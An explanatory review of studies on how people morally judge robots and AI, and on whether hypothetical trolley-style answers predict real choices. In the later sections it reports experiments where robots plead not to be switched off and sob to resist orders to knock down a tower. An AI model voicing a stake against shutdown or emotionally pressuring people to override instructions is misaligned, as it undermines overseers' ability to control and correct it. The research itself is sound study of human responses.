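Zhang and colleagues had Chinese students judge either a railway worker or an "artificial intelligence program" on four 100-point scales: morality, permissibility, wrongness and blame. In the first experiment, 195 students read the switch dilemma. They gave the AI about 12 points more blame than the worker and rated its behaviour about 9 points less moral, whether or not it threw the switch. Ratings of permissibility and wrongness did not differ significantly between the AI and the worker, and there was no sign of the asymmetry seen in the mine dilemma.

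In the second experiment, 194 students read the footbridge dilemma. They judged pushing the man more harshly than doing nothing on all four scales, and it made no significant difference who pushed him. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the switch dilemma leads people to reflect, which draws attention to who is deciding, while the footbridge dilemma provokes an emotional reaction to the act. They acknowledge that this is speculation. Alternatively, students may have found it hard to imagine a computer program pushing a man off a bridge and so paid little attention to who did the pushing.

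A third experiment gave 236 students both dilemmas. In the switch dilemma, the extra blame for the AI shrank from 12 points to less than 4, and a difference of about 9 points appeared in permissibility, where the first experiment had found none. Zhang and colleagues see the results as consistent. Students were somewhat harsher on the AI in the switch dilemma in both experiments, but the difference shifted from one question to another, so it is weak evidence about any single question.

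Whether a replication succeeded can depend on which question participants were asked. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz as finding that people apply the same norms to humans and robots, because judgments of wrongness did not differ. *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* (Laakasuo, 2023) cites what seems to be the same study as a successful replication, because Japanese participants evaluated a robot more negatively than a human for doing nothing. The study's title, *Blaming the reluctant robot*, suggests that the second description is about blame, in which case both summaries may be accurate.

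The task also matters. Laakasuo describes earlier research in which people accepted a human nurse's decision to medicate a patient by force, but not the same decision by a machine. Yet they accepted either one disobeying an order that might violate the patient's autonomy. In another study, people disapproved when a rescue robot left one innocent victim to save two drunk people who had caused the accident, but they accepted either choice from a human lifeguard. This is hard to reconcile with a general expectation that robots should save as many people as possible. A result from the mine is therefore weak evidence about the refused medicine, for which the forced-medication study is a closer match.

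### What the robot looks like

If researchers describe the agent only as "a robot", participants have to imagine what it looks like. Some will picture a metal arm on wheels and others an android from a film, so the researchers don't control the robot's appearance. Showing a picture makes what participants imagine more uniform, but the results may then apply only to robots that look like the one shown.

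The mechanical and humanoid robots in the mine experiments were described identically and differed only in the drawings. In the first experiment, participants gave the humanoid robot 10.3 points more blame for acting than for doing nothing. They also blamed the repairman more for acting, but blamed the mechanical robot more for doing nothing. Malle and Scheutz call this the first demonstration that a robot's appearance affects moral judgments, but when they compared the two robots directly, the difference was not significant (*p* = 0.11). They had placed the AI, which they drew without a robotic body, at the opposite end of the scale from the human, yet people blamed it in the same pattern as the human. Malle and Scheutz suspect that people had no clear idea what an AI is and fell back on their general sense of right and wrong.

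Laakasuo tested whether the *uncanny valley*, the unease people feel about robots that look almost but not quite human, affects moral judgments. In the first study, 624 people saw a full-body photograph of a human or one of four robots and rated the morality of its decisions in footbridge-type dilemmas. Appearance had no overall effect, but participants approved less of the sacrifice when one of the two creepiest robots made it (*p* = 0.04) and more of the refusal when one of them held back (*p* = 0.02). Laakasuo had predicted only the first effect. One of the two creepy robots looked very mechanical, so participants judged a sacrifice harshly when it was made by the kind of robot that people had judged leniently in the mine dilemma. Laakasuo thinks this study probably differed because its dilemmas were more personal, but the studies also used different pictures and questions.

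The second study showed 221 visitors to a Finnish library computer-generated faces ranging from human to robot. The faces made no significant difference, and Laakasuo concludes that only realistic images produce the effect. The problem with this conclusion is that something besides the pictures must have differed between the two studies. Both used the same dilemmas, but whether the agent made the sacrifice had a very large effect on the ratings in the first study and no significant effect in the library.

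### What the text says about it

Changing one phrase removed the asymmetry in the mine scenario. In the first experiment, half the participants read that the robot or repairman had to decide whether to "switch the train onto the side rail", and the other half read "direct the train toward the single miner". Both phrases describe the same movement of the train, but the second makes the victim more prominent, and the asymmetry was zero among participants who read it.

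Verbs can also make a machine seem more or less like an agent. Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, gave each of 122 students one of two versions of a story about "Dr. A.I.", a language model whose advice put several people in hospital and killed one. In one version, the AI "tried" to give accurate advice, "knew" things about its users and "made an error". In the other, a company designed the AI, which then generated the dangerous recommendation.

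On average, the wording made almost no difference to how responsible students held the AI, with scores of 49.9 and 49.1 out of 100. Petersen and Almor found an effect only among students with little experience of AI, who held it more responsible when the text described it as acting. They also report that this version reduced the responsibility students assigned to the company, although the company's raw average was slightly higher with this wording (72.1 against 69.3). The reported reduction comes from a model in which the effect of wording varies with experience, so it does not describe the average student. The two stories also differ in content, since only one states outright that the AI made an error.

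A robot's description of itself may matter less. In *Framing Effects on Judgments of Social Robots' (Im)Moral Behaviors* (Banks and Koban, 2021), 410 people watched videos of a humanlike robot called Ray. Ray first said it lived by one of five rules: to help itself, to help others, or to do what is logical, good or normal. It then described seven morally ambiguous things it had done, such as hurting someone to protect friends, and participants rated how good each action was and how responsible Ray was for it. The stated rule had no overall effect on either rating. Hurting someone scored lowest when Ray's rule was to help others (3.3 out of 7, compared with 4.3 when its rule was to do what is logical). Perhaps people saw hypocrisy, but none of the differences between individual rules was statistically significant.

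A repeat of the study with 76 students and the robot in the room also found almost no effect, though it had only about 15 people per rule. In the video study, 34% of participants could not identify the rule Ray had just stated. The result is therefore better evidence that people pay little attention to such statements than that they don't care about a robot's principles. Other background information can have an effect. *Neural dynamics of mental state attribution to social robot faces* (2025) found that emotional information about a robot can make its actions seem more intentional, and people consider intention when they assign blame.

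### When the participant has to act

In these experiments, participants judged what someone else had done. Eich, Klichowicz and Bocklisch (2023), in *How automation level influences moral decisions of humans collaborating with industrial robots*, instead asked participants what they would do themselves. In one scenario, a factory robot leaves its area and heads for five colleagues at a deadly speed. The participant can stop it only by pushing a heavier colleague into its path. The 222 participants, mostly students, said on a four-point scale whether they would push.

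There were eight dilemmas, four about deaths and four about injuries. In each set of four, the human and the robot worked more closely together from one dilemma to the next. They had separate tasks in separate areas at the first level, shared a task without touching at the second, handed parts to each other at the third, and moved a part together at the fourth. Participants chose the utilitarian option more often in the injury dilemmas than in the death dilemmas and, overall, more often when they worked more closely with the robot. Eich and colleagues suggest that people may adapt to a rational machine or shift responsibility to it.

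The design cannot show that closeness caused the change. Everyone read the dilemmas in the same order, from the lowest level to the highest, so participants may have become more willing to make sacrifices as they went on. Each combination of level and type of harm also had only one dilemma, and the accidents differed. At levels one and three the robot moved erratically for no stated reason, while the deadly accidents at levels two and four arose from its normal work with heavy parts. The robot's autonomy also increased along with its closeness, so the study cannot separate their effects. A better version would describe the same accident at all four levels and show the levels in random order.

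### Which differences hold up

*Robots in the moral loop*, a November 2025 study of military AI advisers, summarises earlier research as showing that people blame humans more for harmful action and robots more for harmful inaction, and that a humanlike design weakens this contrast. The first claim has some support in the mine experiments with neutral wording, but not in the largest of them or in the switch experiment by Zhang and colleagues. Support for the second claim is even weaker.

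The better-supported findings are that most people are willing to judge a machine morally, and that their judgments of humans and machines differ more readily in blame or responsibility than in wrongness. Neither humans nor machines are consistently judged more harshly. People held the human pilot more responsible than the robot pilot, but blamed the AI program more than the railway worker. According to *The Double Standard of Ownership* (2025), people sometimes blame a human driver more than a self-driving car, for example when the driver is supervising the car or sharing control with it. In the medicine case, mentioning that a nurse is supervising the robot could therefore change people's answers about it.

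Another question is whether a machine should make such a decision at all. Zhang and colleagues cite research by Bigman and Gray showing that people dislike letting machines make life-and-death moral decisions. Someone with this view might give a care robot a low rating whatever it does, and the researcher could mistake the rating for an opinion about secrecy.

### Wording the question

Suppose a researcher asks, "Was it right for the robot to betray the man by deciding to tell the nurse?" This question has at least four problems. "Right" could mean allowed, required or simply the better option. "Betray" implies that the robot did wrong. "Deciding" suggests a mind that some participants don't believe the robot has. Finally, participants who think no robot should handle such matters can only answer no.

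It is better to ask several plain questions:

- **Before the participant knows the outcome:** "Is the robot allowed to inform the nurse of the refusal?" and then "Is it required to?"
- **After the participant knows the outcome:** "The robot informed the nurse. Was it morally wrong to inform her?"
- **About blame:** "How much blame, if any, does each of these deserve for the nurse being informed: the robot, the company that made it, the manager who set it up?" The robot's line also needs a box for "a robot cannot deserve blame", so that a zero has only one meaning.
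- **About the role itself:** "Should a robot be allowed to handle refusals of this kind at all?"

The human version should change only "the robot" to "the carer" and the list of others who might share the blame. The verbs should suit both a person and a machine, so "inform" is a better choice than "confide in", which suits only a person. The researcher should also describe the carer's knowledge and authority in the same terms as the robot's. Otherwise, participants may blame the carer more simply because they assume a human could have changed the man's mind.

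When one person answers all these questions, the earlier answers can influence the later ones. In the mine experiments, participants always said whether the action was wrong, and typed out their reasons, before they rated the blame. Someone who has just written a defence of the robot will probably hesitate to blame it. If the study is mainly about blame, the researcher can ask about blame first, or give each question to a different group. Before the main study, a few people should read the scenario, explain each question in their own words and describe the robot they imagined. If half describe a metal arm and half an android, the scenario needs a picture of the robot.

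## Hypothetical answers and choices with real consequences

Suppose 100 carers read the repaired medicine case and 60 say that they would tell the nurse. A researcher then observes the same carers at work, and 60 tell the nurse when a resident really refuses his tablet. The totals match, but perhaps only 36 carers are in both groups, as would be expected by chance. The survey would then predict the group's total but not what any one carer will do. Conversely, if 90 carers tell the nurse, the survey's total was too low, but the answers may still show which carers were most likely to stay silent. Whether the totals match and whether answers predict individual behaviour are separate questions, and the evidence on them differs.

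### Making a dilemma more real

Researchers can make a written dilemma more realistic in stages. A film shows participants the people and the place, so they don't have to imagine them, but they cannot change what happens. In virtual reality, participants act and see the result, though nobody gets hurt. When the stakes are real but small, such as a dollar or a meal, another person loses something. In the most realistic version, the participant's choice causes pain to someone in the same room.

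Francis, Howard and colleagues (2016), in *Virtual Morality*, gave 20 people the footbridge dilemma in writing and used a virtual reality headset to put another 20 on the footbridge. The headset group stood behind a large man while a train approached five people on the track. A voice told them they could save the five by pushing the man, and they had ten seconds to push him with a joystick or do nothing. Seventy percent of this group pushed him. Only 10% of the readers said they would push him, and 20% said doing so was morally acceptable.

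That is 14 people against two, a large gap even for such small groups, and a second study with a different kind of participant found a difference in the same direction. Francis and colleagues suggest that people give more weight to the result of doing nothing when they can see the victims. But the headset group, unlike the readers, had also just practised by pushing an object through virtual space, and the voice had told them that pushing was the way to save people. Some participants may also have pushed the man to see what would happen, since nobody could get hurt. Heart rates rose more during the virtual dilemma than during the practice task, so people were not indifferent, but excitement would also raise heart rates.

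### Losing money and meals

Gold, Pulford and Colman (2014), in *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real*, replaced the deaths in a runaway-train dilemma with lost prize money. In their first experiment, 1,215 people read about Peter, who could divert either a runaway train or a ball in a game show. The ball was about to knock out five contestants, who would lose their prize money, but Peter could make it knock out one contestant instead. Participants found the game show more believable than the train. In the train version, more people thought Peter should act if he was a passenger than if he was a bystander. The pattern reversed when contestants stood to lose £200,000, with more people thinking he should act if he was in the audience than if he was a contestant.

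Gold and colleagues then staged the game in a laboratory with small real losses, and participants judged a real person's decision as it was being made. Judgments of what the person should do returned to the pattern found in the train scenario, while the person's role no longer affected judgments of moral rightness. A researcher who had used only the believable written version would have got the direction of the effect wrong.

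The same team also had participants make the choice themselves. As Carron and colleagues describe it, participants saw photographs and short biographies of children in a Ugandan orphanage and learned that their decisions would affect a donation. They could click a switch so that one child, rather than five, lost a meal. Among British participants, 80% clicked it, compared with 91% who said they would in a hypothetical version. Among Chinese participants, the figures were 49% and 73%. Participants were less willing to sacrifice one child's meal when the stakes were real, the opposite of what happened on the virtual footbridge.

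Only a comparison with a hypothetical version of the same task isolates the effect of making the loss real. Carron and colleagues report that, in one of the team's studies, fewer people said they would act in a standard trolley case than acted for the orphans. This difference doesn't establish that real stakes increase sacrifice, because the trolley case also replaces children missing a meal with railway workers facing death.

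None of these comparisons shows whether a person's written answers predict that same person's behaviour. *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas* (Dickinson, 2026) tested this with 301 people who had answered written trolley problems four to five years earlier. In the new study, they chose which of two tracks a trolley would take, and any participants on that track would lose their $1 bonuses. Each person made 15 such choices, knowing that one scenario, picked at random, would count for real. People who had always chosen fewer deaths in the written problems were 13 percentage points more likely than the others to always choose the smaller loss of money.

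The link lasted four years, which is impressive, but it may not be mainly about sacrifice. In half of the 12 scenarios with unequal losses, one track was empty, so participants could avoid all harm. In the other six, someone had to lose a bonus either way, and the difference shrank to 7 points and was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. About 87% of participants always chose the smaller loss in those six, which left few exceptions to predict. Among the personal characteristics, the score on a test of careful thinking was the most reliable predictor, so part of the overall link may come from people who take care over any task.

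### The mouse experiment

Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, gave people a choice that appeared to involve real physical pain. First, 208 students read ten written dilemmas online and rated how morally appropriate each sacrifice was on a five-point scale. They also filled in questionnaires on traits such as empathy and psychopathy. One to two weeks later, they were due at the laboratory one at a time. Fifteen didn't come and one left on seeing the equipment, so 192 made the choice.

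Each student saw an electroshock machine connected to two cages, one holding five mice and the other a single mouse. The experimenter said that after 20 seconds the machine would give the five mice a very painful but non-lethal shock, unless the student pressed a button to shock the single mouse instead. The experimenter then started a timer and stayed in the room without speaking. The shocks were fake, so nothing happened when the time ran out. A separate group of 83 students rated the same ten dilemmas, read a description of the mice and the button, and said whether they would press it.

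Among the students facing real mice, 84% pressed the button, while 66% of those who only imagined the mice said they would. This table compares that gap with the earlier ones.

| Choice | Said they would | Did |
|---|---|---|
| Push the man off the footbridge (virtual) | 10% | 70% |
| Take a meal from one child instead of five, British participants | 91% | 80% |
| Take a meal from one child instead of five, Chinese participants | 73% | 49% |
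| Send the shock to one mouse instead of five | 66% | 84% |

For the second question, Bostyn and colleagues tested whether students who approved more of the ten written sacrifices were more likely to press. The odds of pressing are the number who press divided by the number who don't. The paper reports *odds ratios*, which are what those odds are multiplied by when a student's average approval rises by one point. For the imagined mice, the odds ratio was 2.14. A student with a 66% chance of saying yes has odds of 66 to 34, or 1.94, and one more point of approval raises the odds to 4.15, or a chance of 81%. For the real mice, the odds ratio was 1.35, which would raise the chance of pressing from 84% to 88%. This ratio was not significantly different from 1, which would mean no link.

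Students who approved more of sacrifices in their written answers pressed the button sooner in the real choice, had fewer doubts afterwards and felt less uncomfortable. The traits did not predict who pressed. Students who scored higher on psychopathy had approved more of the written sacrifices, as in earlier research, but they were no more likely to press the button. Bostyn and colleagues take this as a sign that people who pressed were trying to limit harm and did not lack empathy.

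One weakness is that the students doubted the shocks were real. Afterwards, they said they had been 55% certain, on average, that no shock would come. Bostyn and colleagues answer that only 12 students were completely certain of this, that most felt very uncomfortable, and that the results did not change when they left out the sceptics or took everyone's level of scepticism into account. Hindsight may also have inflated the 55%, since students gave the figure after seeing that no shock came. Still, a student who half suspects a trick has less reason to hesitate over hurting the single mouse, which could explain some of the gap between 66% and 84%.

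Another difference is that students facing real mice had rated the ten dilemmas a week or two before choosing, while the others seem to have answered everything in one sitting. Answers given minutes apart tend to agree more closely than answers given weeks apart, so the written ratings might have predicted the imagined choice better than the real one even if it made no difference whether the mice were real.

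### The exchange in *Psychological Science*

The journal published four commentaries on the experiment and a reply by Bostyn and Roets (2019). Evans and Brandt (2019) made the most important statistical criticism, that Bostyn and colleagues had never tested whether the link between written answers and choices differed between the groups. Chen and colleagues' claim about performance in pill sorting has the same problem. Evans and Brandt combined the groups and tested the difference. It was not significant (*p* = 0.32), and written answers predicted choices across all 275 students.

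Evans and Brandt also calculated a *Bayes factor*, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. The data were 3.47 times as likely if the links were equally strong as if they differed, which counts as moderate evidence. But they acknowledged that the study had only a 46% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference. They accepted that the totals differed, but argued that the experiment cannot show that written answers predict real choices any worse than they predict imagined ones.

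Bostyn and Roets agreed that their study could not settle whether the links differ, and said they had never designed it to. They compared the combined analysis to a drug company pooling a trial of an ineffective new drug with a small trial of radiotherapy, then reporting that its treatments work. But they still argued that the results from the group with real mice were, on their own, good evidence against a link. They calculated that this group had at least a 97% chance of revealing a link as strong as the one for imagined mice.

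The published results suggest that this figure is too high. An odds ratio of 1.35 with the reported test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7 to 2.7, which includes both 1 (no association) and 2.14, the value for the imagined mice. With this much uncertainty, the test would have detected an odds ratio of 2.14 only a little more than half the time. One reason is that only about 31 students refused to press, too few to show much about how they differ from the others. The experiment therefore leaves open whether written answers predict the real choice about as well as they predict the imagined one, or not at all.

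Bostyn and Roets also reported a Bayes factor of 5.11 in favour of a stronger link for imagined mice and compared it with the 3.47. The two numbers do not seem comparable, because the 5.11 closely matches the odds that the difference is positive rather than negative, which is not a test of whether the difference is zero.

Plunkett and Greene, whose commentary Bostyn and Roets summarise, used a different measure. Students had also rated how appropriate it was to refuse each sacrifice, and Plunkett and Greene subtracted this rating from the rating of the sacrifice. The difference predicted who pressed the real button, but only with borderline significance. Bostyn and Roets object that the subtraction loses information, because a student who finds both options appropriate gets the same score as one who finds neither appropriate. That criticism is fair, but the borderline result is another reason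 not to rule out a link.

Plunkett and Greene objected more broadly that trolley dilemmas are for studying how the mind works, by comparing versions such as the switch and the footbridge, and not for ranking people. Bostyn and Roets think both uses are legitimate, and add that comparing a dilemma involving real mice with one involving imagined mice is itself a comparison of two versions.

In another commentary, Białek, Turpin and Fugelsang argued that few people face such a choice but everyone judges the choices of others, so hypothetical answers are worth studying even if they don't predict what people would do. Bostyn and Roets largely agreed. Colman, Gold and Pulford objected to the deception, which may make participants suspicious. Bostyn and Roets replied that really shocking the mice at the end would not have made the set-up more believable beforehand. This is true of a single experiment,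 but students who have heard of fake shocks in earlier studies will be harder to convince. Bostyn and Roets conceded that deception can create distrust in later research.

They also suggested why the experiments with meals and mice had opposite results. The children would lose meals that existed only because of the experiment, weeks later and on another continent, whereas the mice seemed about to suffer immediately in the same room. People may treat causing pain differently from withholding a gift. However, the experiments also had different victims, so we cannot tell from them which difference matters. Bostyn and colleagues published a replication of the mouse experiment in 2025. Dickinson cites it and describes the results of such work with mice as mixed.

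### Real shocks to people

The newest version of *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* (Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies in which 794 participants decided who would receive a real electric shock. Bostyn describes the procedure in *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*. Participants first answered written dilemmas, such as whether a general should bomb a terrorist hideout next to a kindergarten. Two weeks later, they entered a room where three confederates sat with electrodes on their wrists. Two of the three would receive a painful but safe shock unless the participant redirected it to the third by going over to that person, making eye contact and pressing a button attached to their shoulder.

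The first study varied whether participants had to be close to the person they chose, and the second varied the gender of the confederates. Neither made a significant difference to what people did. But in written dilemmas, physical contact seems to matter a great deal, judging by the gap between the switch and the footbridge in the survey of 42 countries. Gold's team found a similar gap between judgment and behavior with the orphans' meals. Fewer people thought it permissible to drag a photograph of one child into the path of the threat than to click the switch, but the share who did it was not significantly different. The shock study is not a direct test of the footbridge result, because touching a shoulder is a much milder act than pushing a man to his death.

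This time, written answers did predict real choices, but Bostyn has described the strength of the link in different ways. *Beyond Hypotheticals* (Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version with 438 participants, states in its abstract that the answers "predict real-life behavior". The newest abstract states that they "moderately predict" it, and Bostyn's essay for general readers calls the link "only very modest". Neither the abstracts nor the essay gives an effect size.

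The descriptions may be compatible. Psychologists often call a correlation of about 0.3 moderate. With a correlation of that size, and with both the written answers and the real choices splitting people in half, the answers would correctly predict 65% of the choices, compared with 50% for guessing. A psychologist could reasonably call this moderate and still warn the public that it is a poor guide to what any one person will do. Either description is more favourable to written dilemmas than the mouse study's conclusion that they have "little predictive value for actual behavior".

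Several changes could have made the link easier to detect. There were four times as many participants, the victims were people, as in most written dilemmas, and harming one to save two is a more evenly balanced choice than harming one to save five. But using people also weakened the dilemma, because someone who has agreed to wear electrodes has less reason to complain than Thomson's man on the footbridge. Bostyn and colleagues had pointed out in 2018 that human victims would have to consent, and they chose mice partly because they thought voluntary victims would distort a basic premise of the trolley problem.

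### Choosing a second time

After watching the shocks, participants faced the same choice again with the same three people, and about a third switched. Bostyn writes that the first decision gave no information about the second. This can be true even though about two-thirds of people repeated their choice. If 80% chose the single person each time, whatever they did before, 16% would switch away from the single person and another 16% towards them, for a total of 32%.

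Most of those who switched did so mainly to spread the harm fairly. A participant who has just had the single person shocked knows that this person has already suffered and the other two have not. This history changes the situation even though the numbers are the same, so switching does not show that the participant is inconsistent. Written dilemmas usually leave out such history, but in a care home, staff and residents remember what the robot did yesterday.

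Some participants talked about one person suffering instead of two, or about refusing to harm anyone, but other reasons fit the usual labels poorly. Some people left the shock with the pair because, as one put it, "they have each other". A researcher would record that choice as deontological, even though the person was thinking about how much each option would hurt. Others wanted to leave the matter to fate so that they would not be responsible. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, a critique from December 2025, argues that the habit of labelling action "utilitarian" and inaction "deontological" has helped a disputed theory of moral judgment persist. The participants' explanations are a good reason to stop using these labels this way, or at least to ask people why they chose as they did.

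### When written scenarios are all a designer can afford

None of these experiments involved a robot, and all of them were about harming a few to spare others, so they are indirect evidence about the case of a refused tablet. They still suggest how far a designer can trust a written survey about that case.

A survey is best suited to finding out what people think a robot should do. The manager who sets the robot's rules also decides about imagined residents, at a desk with time to think, so her situation is closer to a survey respondent's than to that of a nurse at the bedside. It is harder to use a survey to predict what nurses will do. If 60% of them say they would report the refusal, the designer should present that figure as the share who said so, not the share who would do it. There is no standard correction for the difference, because real consequences increased sacrifice in some experiments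 and reduced it in others.

Researchers should be similarly cautious about differences between versions of a scenario. A written study might find that people want the robot to keep a secret when it stands next to the man but not when it monitors him from another room. The effects of role in the game show and of closeness in the shock study suggest that such a difference could shrink or reverse when the consequences are real.

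Some improvements take very little extra work. The designer can ask separately what is acceptable and what the participant would do, and invite a reason for each answer. After the first choice, the designer can describe what happened next ("The robot told the nurse, and the man has not spoken to it since. Today he refuses again.") and ask again. If many people change their answer, a rule that treats every refusal as the first will probably not satisfy them.

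Participants might also write what they think the researcher wants to hear. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* included a test of this with 752 American adults, who read a dilemma about a vet who makes animals suffer in order to develop cures. There was no sign that pressure towards a particular answer changed their judgments. People may still want to look good to others, which Bostyn and colleagues suggest is one reason hypothetical answers differ from behaviour.

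If a little money is left over, the designer can check one result against a small real choice. Suppose one participant has made a mistake on a form and asks for it to stay private, but will lose part of his fee unless someone reports it. A second participant must decide whether to report it, which sets the first participant's welfare against his wishes, much as the medicine case does. Everyone in the deciding role would first answer the written medicine scenario. Two weeks later, a random half would make the real choice about the form, and the other half would only imagine it. Random assignment and an equal delay would avoid two weaknesses of the mouse experiment. The designer would also need enough participants to test whether the written answers predict the real choice less well than the imagined one.

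## Staging a moral choice with a robot in the room

People who read the medicine case know that a researcher is asking them a moral question. In a live study, participants think they are testing a program or sorting screws until the robot says or does something that forces a choice. They then have a few seconds to act, with the robot in front of them. They may act on their values, but they might do the same thing out of surprise, curiosity, obedience to the experimenter or a suspicion that someone is steering the robot. Researchers cannot tell these explanations apart from behaviour alone, so they have to design the study to separate them.

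### From the cover story to the debriefing

Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching*, tested whether people would switch off a robot that begged them not to. They used a *cover story*, a false but believable account of the study's purpose, telling participants that they were helping to test a new algorithm for the robot's conversation. The experimenter said that the cameras were there to catch the robot's mistakes, then left the room, supposedly to check a data transfer. In fact the experimenter was choosing the robot's replies from another room, and the cameras recorded whether and when people switched it off. The experimenter had pointed out the off button along with several other functions so that nobody would guess its importance.

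Participants then spent about ten minutes with the robot, a NAO like the one Chen and colleagues programmed. They planned a week of activities with it and answered questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. With half of them, the robot joked and talked about itself, for instance claiming it had eaten a pizza as big as itself. With the others, it only confirmed their answers.

Participants heard over a loudspeaker, "If you would like to, you can switch off the robot." In half of the sessions the robot cried, "No! Please do not switch me off!" and said it was scared that it would not get light again. In the other half it stayed silent. Horstmann and colleagues recorded whether people tried to switch it off and how long they waited before first pressing the button. Timing the first press was sensible because 35 of the 71 people who tried needed more than one attempt, and timing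 the shutdown would have counted the time spent on failed attempts as reluctance.

Afterwards, participants explained their decision in writing. The experimenter then held the *debriefing*, in which participants learn what the study was really about and which parts were staged. The order matters because people who already know the plea was scripted may say they never took it seriously.

A robot's plea can itself change the relationship the researcher has built between participant and robot. In *Can You Help Me?* (Flanagan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 100 children met a robot that had a problem. They trusted it more if it asked for help than if it only mentioned the problem, and they felt closer to an emotional robot if it asked. A participant who spares a pleading robot may therefore be responding to an attachment that began with the plea.

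### Robots that ask to stay on

Thirteen of the 43 people who heard the plea left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 who did not hear it. Those who switched it off waited an average of 10.0 seconds after a plea and 4.7 seconds without one. All 14 people who left it on gave reasons, some more than one. Eight felt sorry for the robot and six did not want to act against its will. Three said they had been free to choose, two wondered whether the robot would keep interacting, two were afraid of doing something wrong, and one was surprised.

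People thus cited pity and respect for the robot's wishes more often than curiosity or surprise. But the experiment does not rule out surprise as the cause, because the silent robot did nothing unexpected. A third group could hear the robot shout something equally sudden that expresses no wish, such as a remark about the weather. If as many people in this group left the robot on as in the group that heard the plea, the plea's content would not explain the result.

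Hesitation is even harder to interpret. People waited longest to press the button, 14.4 seconds on average, when a businesslike robot pleaded. When the chatty robot pleaded, they waited only 6.2 seconds, although they had liked it better. Horstmann and colleagues had predicted the opposite, and suggest that the businesslike robot's outburst clashed with people's impression of it as a machine. If so, long pauses partly reflect confusion. A few very slow people probably also raised the average, since the standard deviation was 15.4 seconds. The times also exclude people who never pressed the button, who may have been the most reluctant.

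Another problem is that participants seem to have differed in what they thought the experimenter wanted. They rated the loudspeaker announcement on a scale from 1 (a request) to 5 (a free choice), with a mean of 2.9 and a wide spread. So some of those who left the robot on probably thought they were disobeying, while others thought they were taking an option the experimenter had offered.

Two other studies gave people clearer instructions. In 2007, the robotics researcher Christoph Bartneck had people switch off a talking, cat-like robot that begged for its life while a scientist watched. Popular Science's *Humans have a hard time ‘killing’ robots* reports that they all eventually switched it off. In *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction* (Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi, 2024), the experimenter told Hungarian students to turn off a NAO robot at the end of their task. The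 students then guided the robot across a board of picture tiles or talked to it about a route. As they reached for the button, it said, "Please, don't turn me off. I'm afraid of the dark."

| Study | Instruction about switching off | Did the robot plead? | Left it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartneck, 2007 | Ordered, with a scientist watching | Yes | Nobody |
| Horstmann and colleagues | Offered as an option | Yes | 13 of 43 (30%) |
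| Horstmann and colleagues | Offered as an option | No | 1 of 42 (2%) |
| Őrsi and colleagues | Ordered beforehand | Yes | 35 of 106 (33%), at first |

The 33% (35 people) is the share who stopped and turned to the experimenter, which a person might do out of loyalty to the robot or simply to check the instructions. Some of them told the experimenter that they did not know what to do. The experimenter then assured them that switching the robot off would not harm it, and in the end everyone did so. Őrsi and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they say that the 33% complied with the robot's request instead of the experimenter's instruction.

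There was also no group with a silent robot, so we don't know how many people would have stopped anyway. The participants were speaking English, a foreign language for them, to the first humanoid robot they had ever met. The experimenter stayed in the room behind a partition, explaining that the robot must never be left alone. That could make anyone careful with an expensive machine, and six people said in the interview that they felt inexpert, one of them because they were afraid of ruining it. Far more people, 51, mentioned surprise.

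Őrsi and colleagues found that people who reported more tension about the plea were more likely to leave the robot on. However, participants rated their tension after deciding, and one item on the scale was "I was very unsure whether I should turn NAO off". People who had just asked the experimenter what to do would probably agree with that item, so the link partly reflects the same behaviour measured twice. A better protocol would count refusals separately from requests for help. The experimenter could answer both with "It is up to you", which would leave the decision open.

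How the robot shuts down may also affect the choice. In *It was Tragic*, Oberlender and Erel (2025) asked 40 students to sort screws in front of a robot arm that seemed to follow their work. The students were told that the arm was collecting training data, and were later asked to switch it off to stop it overheating. Of the 20 students who saw all its motors cut out at once, 17 described the movement in negative terms, often as dying, compared with three of the 20 who saw the arm fold itself up slowly first. The interviewer had only asked them to describe their experience, so the question did not suggest death.

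The study suggests that someone who has seen a robot collapse may think of switching it off as more harmful than someone who has seen it fold up, although the arm never pleaded and the study was not about refusing. Researchers who run switch-off studies should therefore report whether participants had seen the robot shut down before, and what the shutdown looked like.

### A robot that protests against an order

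In Briggs and Scheutz's *How Robots Can Affect Human Behavior*, participants told a NAO robot by voice to knock down three towers of cans. They had already watched the robot finish the red one, raise its arms and say it was proud of the tower. When first ordered to destroy it, the robot replied, "Look, I just built the red tower!" After the second order it said, "But I worked really hard on it!" After the third, it said, "Please, no!", knelt and made sobbing noises. After the fourth, it obeyed, walking slowly with its head down.

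In the first experiment, all ten people whose robot did not protest had it knock down the red tower, compared with six of the ten whose robot did protest. The *p*-value of 0.043 that Briggs and Scheutz report is one-sided, and a two-sided test gives 0.087. Two later experiments used only protesting robots. Seven of 14 people spared the tower in one, and seven or eight of 13 did in the other (Briggs and Scheutz give both counts). Across the three experiments, about half of the 37 people who met a protest spared the tower, while none of the ten who met no protest did. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large, although only the first experiment compared the two conditions directly.

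People gave up very little by sparing the red tower. The instruction sheet required them to knock down at least one tower and said that more cans would be better, so they could leave the red tower standing and still complete the task. The result therefore does not show that people would side with a robot against a firm order. Some tried to avoid the choice by offering to help the robot rebuild the tower, a compromise like those participants look for in written dilemmas.

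Briggs and Scheutz also tested whether people were protecting the builder or reacting to the sobbing. In the third experiment, a second robot that had watched the tower being built protested on the builder's behalf. People spared the tower about as often as before, and Briggs and Scheutz conclude that the display of distress matters more than who is wronged. However, the groups compared had only 13 and 14 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a large difference.

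Suspicion is another possible explanation. In the second experiment, people who chose to have the tower knocked down were more confident that the robot was remote-controlled (7.6 against 4.4 on a nine-point scale). That belief may have made the robot easier to ignore, or they may have preferred to believe it after making the robot sob. They were asked about this only after choosing, so their answers fit both explanations. In the third experiment, people were less suspicious overall but did not spare the tower significantly more often, which is weak evidence against the idea that suspicion made the robot easier to ignore.

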